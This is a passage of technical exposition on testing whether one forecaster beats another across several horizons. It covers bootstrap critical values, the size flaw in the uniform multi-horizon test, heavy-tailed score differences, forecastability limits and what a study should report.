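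Quaedvlieg finds critical values for both statistics with a moving block bootstrap. The bootstrap randomly draws blocks of consecutive origins, keeping all horizons from each origin together, and joins them into an artificial sample of the original length. This preserves correlations between horizons and, within each block, correlations over time. The bootstrap then subtracts the original average difference at each horizon, so that the artificial samples represent equally good forecasters, and recomputes each statistic. The critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level is the statistic's 95th percentile over 999 such samples.

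He applied the tests to 170 monthly US macroeconomic series, comparing the squared errors of direct and iterated forecasts from 2 to 24 months ahead. The single-horizon results were erratic. With models that use four past values, the iterated forecasts were significantly better for almost half the series at 19 months but for only about 30% at 20 months. The test of the average favoured the iterated forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series. The test of every horizon favoured them for about 20% when it covered all horizons up to 24 months.

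### The dispute over "better at every horizon"

The 20% figure is probably too high. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) show in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* that Quaedvlieg's test of every horizon has the wrong *size*. The size of a test is its highest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis (the claim under test) when it is true. A 5% test should have a size of at most 5%.

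Here the null hypothesis is that A is no better at one or more horizons. Quaedvlieg's bootstrap covers only the case in which the forecasters are equal at every horizon. The smallest of many t-statistics is then usually negative, so the critical value is low and can be negative. But the null hypothesis is also true if A is much better at every horizon except one, where the two are equal. The smallest t-statistic then almost always comes from that horizon and behaves like a single standard normal variable, which easily exceeds a low critical value.

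With five horizons and independent t-statistics, all five t-statistics exceed −0.12 in 5% of samples if the forecasters are equal everywhere, so −0.12 is the bootstrap's critical value. If the forecasters are equal at only one horizon and A is much better at the others, the test leads to the false conclusion that A is better everywhere in about 55% of samples. Real horizons are positively correlated, which reduces the problem, but in simulations with correlated horizons, Monschang and colleagues found that the error rate still rose steeply with the number of horizons.

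Their replacement keeps the same statistic but uses the ordinary one-sided critical value of 1.645, so A must be significantly better at each horizon separately. The test needs no bootstrap and no correction for multiple testing, because extra horizons only make the claim harder to establish.

The new test is valid but hard to pass. Suppose A's expected t-statistic is 2 at each of five independent horizons. A then has a 64% chance of passing at any one horizon, but only an 11% chance of passing at all five, as the new test requires. A test of the equally weighted average would almost certainly detect the advantage, since its expected t-statistic is 4.5. Failing the new test is therefore not evidence that A is worse at any horizon.

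Monschang and colleagues repeated the analysis for four of Quaedvlieg's series. For two of them, a manufacturing and trade ratio and an interest rate, Quaedvlieg had found the iterated forecasts uniformly better whatever the longest horizon. With the new critical value, the result was significant only when the longest horizon was two months. In the other two series, the significant results disappeared. This criticism doesn't apply to the test of the average, because its null hypothesis concerns a single number, though that test does depend on the chosen weights.

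### What changes with the CRPS and the log score

The Diebold–Mariano formula is the same for any score, but the score affects how well the normal approximation works. A few outcomes can dominate the log score, as the pandemic quarters did in the comparison of models with and without skewed shocks. In the earlier example with a normal and a Student's $t$ forecast, the normal forecast scored 0.1 better in each of the first 99 cases, so the differences had no variance and the evidence in its favor looked overwhelming. With the extreme 100th case included, the average difference was −0.006 with a standard error of 0.106, which is no evidence for either forecast.

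Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, study score differences with infinite variance. They describe heavy tails by an index $\kappa$, where the chance of a value beyond $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\kappa}$. The variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2. Squaring an error halves the index, so forecast errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance.

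The same applies to the log scores of two normal forecasts with different fixed variances, because their difference grows with the square of the outcome. The CRPS is safer. From its definition,

$$|\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)-\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y)|\le 2\int|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx,$$

so an extreme outcome can't produce a large difference unless the forecasts themselves are far apart. They can be far apart in turbulent periods if the forecasters' estimates of volatility differ, so the CRPS reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it.

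In simulations with skewed heavy tails and 1,000 observations, Frederiksen and colleagues measured how often a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis:

| Tail index of the differences | Diebold–Mariano | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 50.4% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 4.6% |

The Diebold–Mariano test was wrong 70.6% of the time at a tail index of 1.1, even with 100,000 observations. Its error rate was close to 5% when the tails were symmetric. Subsampling, the recommended alternative, recomputes a similar statistic on many short stretches of the data and uses the results to set the critical values. It works much better for moderately heavy tails, but needs very large samples at an index of 1.1.

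The choice of test can change the conclusion on real data. For risk forecasts of emerging-market exchange rates, a model of changing volatility beat all nine competitors under the standard test. With subsampling, there was no longer evidence that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were worse than the more sophisticated ones.

Scores for extreme quantiles raise a similar difficulty even when the outcomes are bounded. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that the effective sample size is the number of outcomes beyond the forecast quantiles. A year of 250 trading days contains only about six losses beyond a correct 97.5% quantile. If none occurs, the less cautious forecaster scores better every day by a predictable margin, and the Diebold–Mariano test can find a significant difference in her favour even if her forecasts are no better. In 250-day comparisons of risk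 models for seven stock indices, Coelho found that 18.4% of significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious model. A bootstrap version of the test largely fixed the problem in his simulations.

The t-statistic can't be computed if any log score is infinite. If B gives zero density to an outcome and A doesn't, the average difference is infinite and has no standard error. If both give it zero density, the difference is undefined. Dropping these cases would hide the worst errors, so the evaluator should report how many there are and which forecaster made them, and test the difference in CRPS instead. The evaluator can also require every forecaster to mix in a small share of the same wide distribution, if this rule is announced before the forecasts are due.

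### How far ahead a comparison is useful

Long horizons have fewer independent outcomes and usually more variable CRPS differences, so a long-horizon advantage that looks large may be poorly measured. This uncertainty can also make the overall average less certain, because long horizons often dominate an average CRPS. Quaedvlieg mentions weighting each horizon in inverse proportion to the variance of its CRPS differences. These weights make the average more precise, but they can also change which forecaster has the better average if the ranking differs between horizons, so precision alone is a poor reason to choose them.

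Forecasts may stop containing useful information beyond some horizon. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, define this limit as the last horizon at which the expected squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcome. Beyond it, the forecast is no better than the long-run mean. They test one horizon after another and stop at the first where the forecast is not significantly better than that mean. Because a forecasting model usually includes the constant mean as a special case, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano critical values don't apply, so Breitung and Knüppel derive modified tests.

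The average forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area were found to contain little information more than two to four quarters ahead. For GDP growth, the average limit across countries was two quarters.

A limit found this way depends on the sample size as well as on the forecasts. For the earlier series that moves 10% of the way back to zero at each step, the ideal forecast explains 81% of the variance one step ahead, 43% at four steps and 3% at sixteen. Some information remains at every horizon, but a test on a few dozen outcomes is unlikely to detect that 3%.

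The limit also applies only to the mean. Forecasts of daily share returns may contain almost no information about the mean, yet still predict whether the next week will be calm or volatile. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the forecast's CRPS or log score with that of the long-run distribution. For series with no long-run distribution, such as the random walk, Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to the changes. The random walk's changes are unpredictable at every horizon.

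### What to report

A confidence interval shows how large the difference in average scores might be, which a t-statistic or the word "significant" alone does not. For the forecaster whose mean was one unit too high, the four-step difference was 0.125 with a corrected standard error of 0.083, so the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with one more than twice the estimate.

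For readers to judge a claim that one forecaster is better over many horizons, a study should give:

- **Scores by horizon:** every forecaster's average at each horizon, with the units and the sign convention, as well as the overall average.
- **Weights:** the weight on each horizon, the order of averaging, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results.
- **Origins:** their number, dates and spacing, and the number of outcomes at each horizon. With 144 monthly origins, the sixteen-month forecasts cover only about nine separate periods.
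- **Benchmark:** exactly how it was built, which data it used, and its own scores.
- **Missing and infinite values:** how many each forecaster had, at which horizons, and what the evaluator did with them.
- **Intervals:** one for the difference at each horizon and one for the weighted average, with the number of lags or the block length behind the standard errors.

It also helps to publish the score differences for every origin and horizon, so that readers can apply their own weights, try a different correction for overlap, and check whether the result depends on a few dates.
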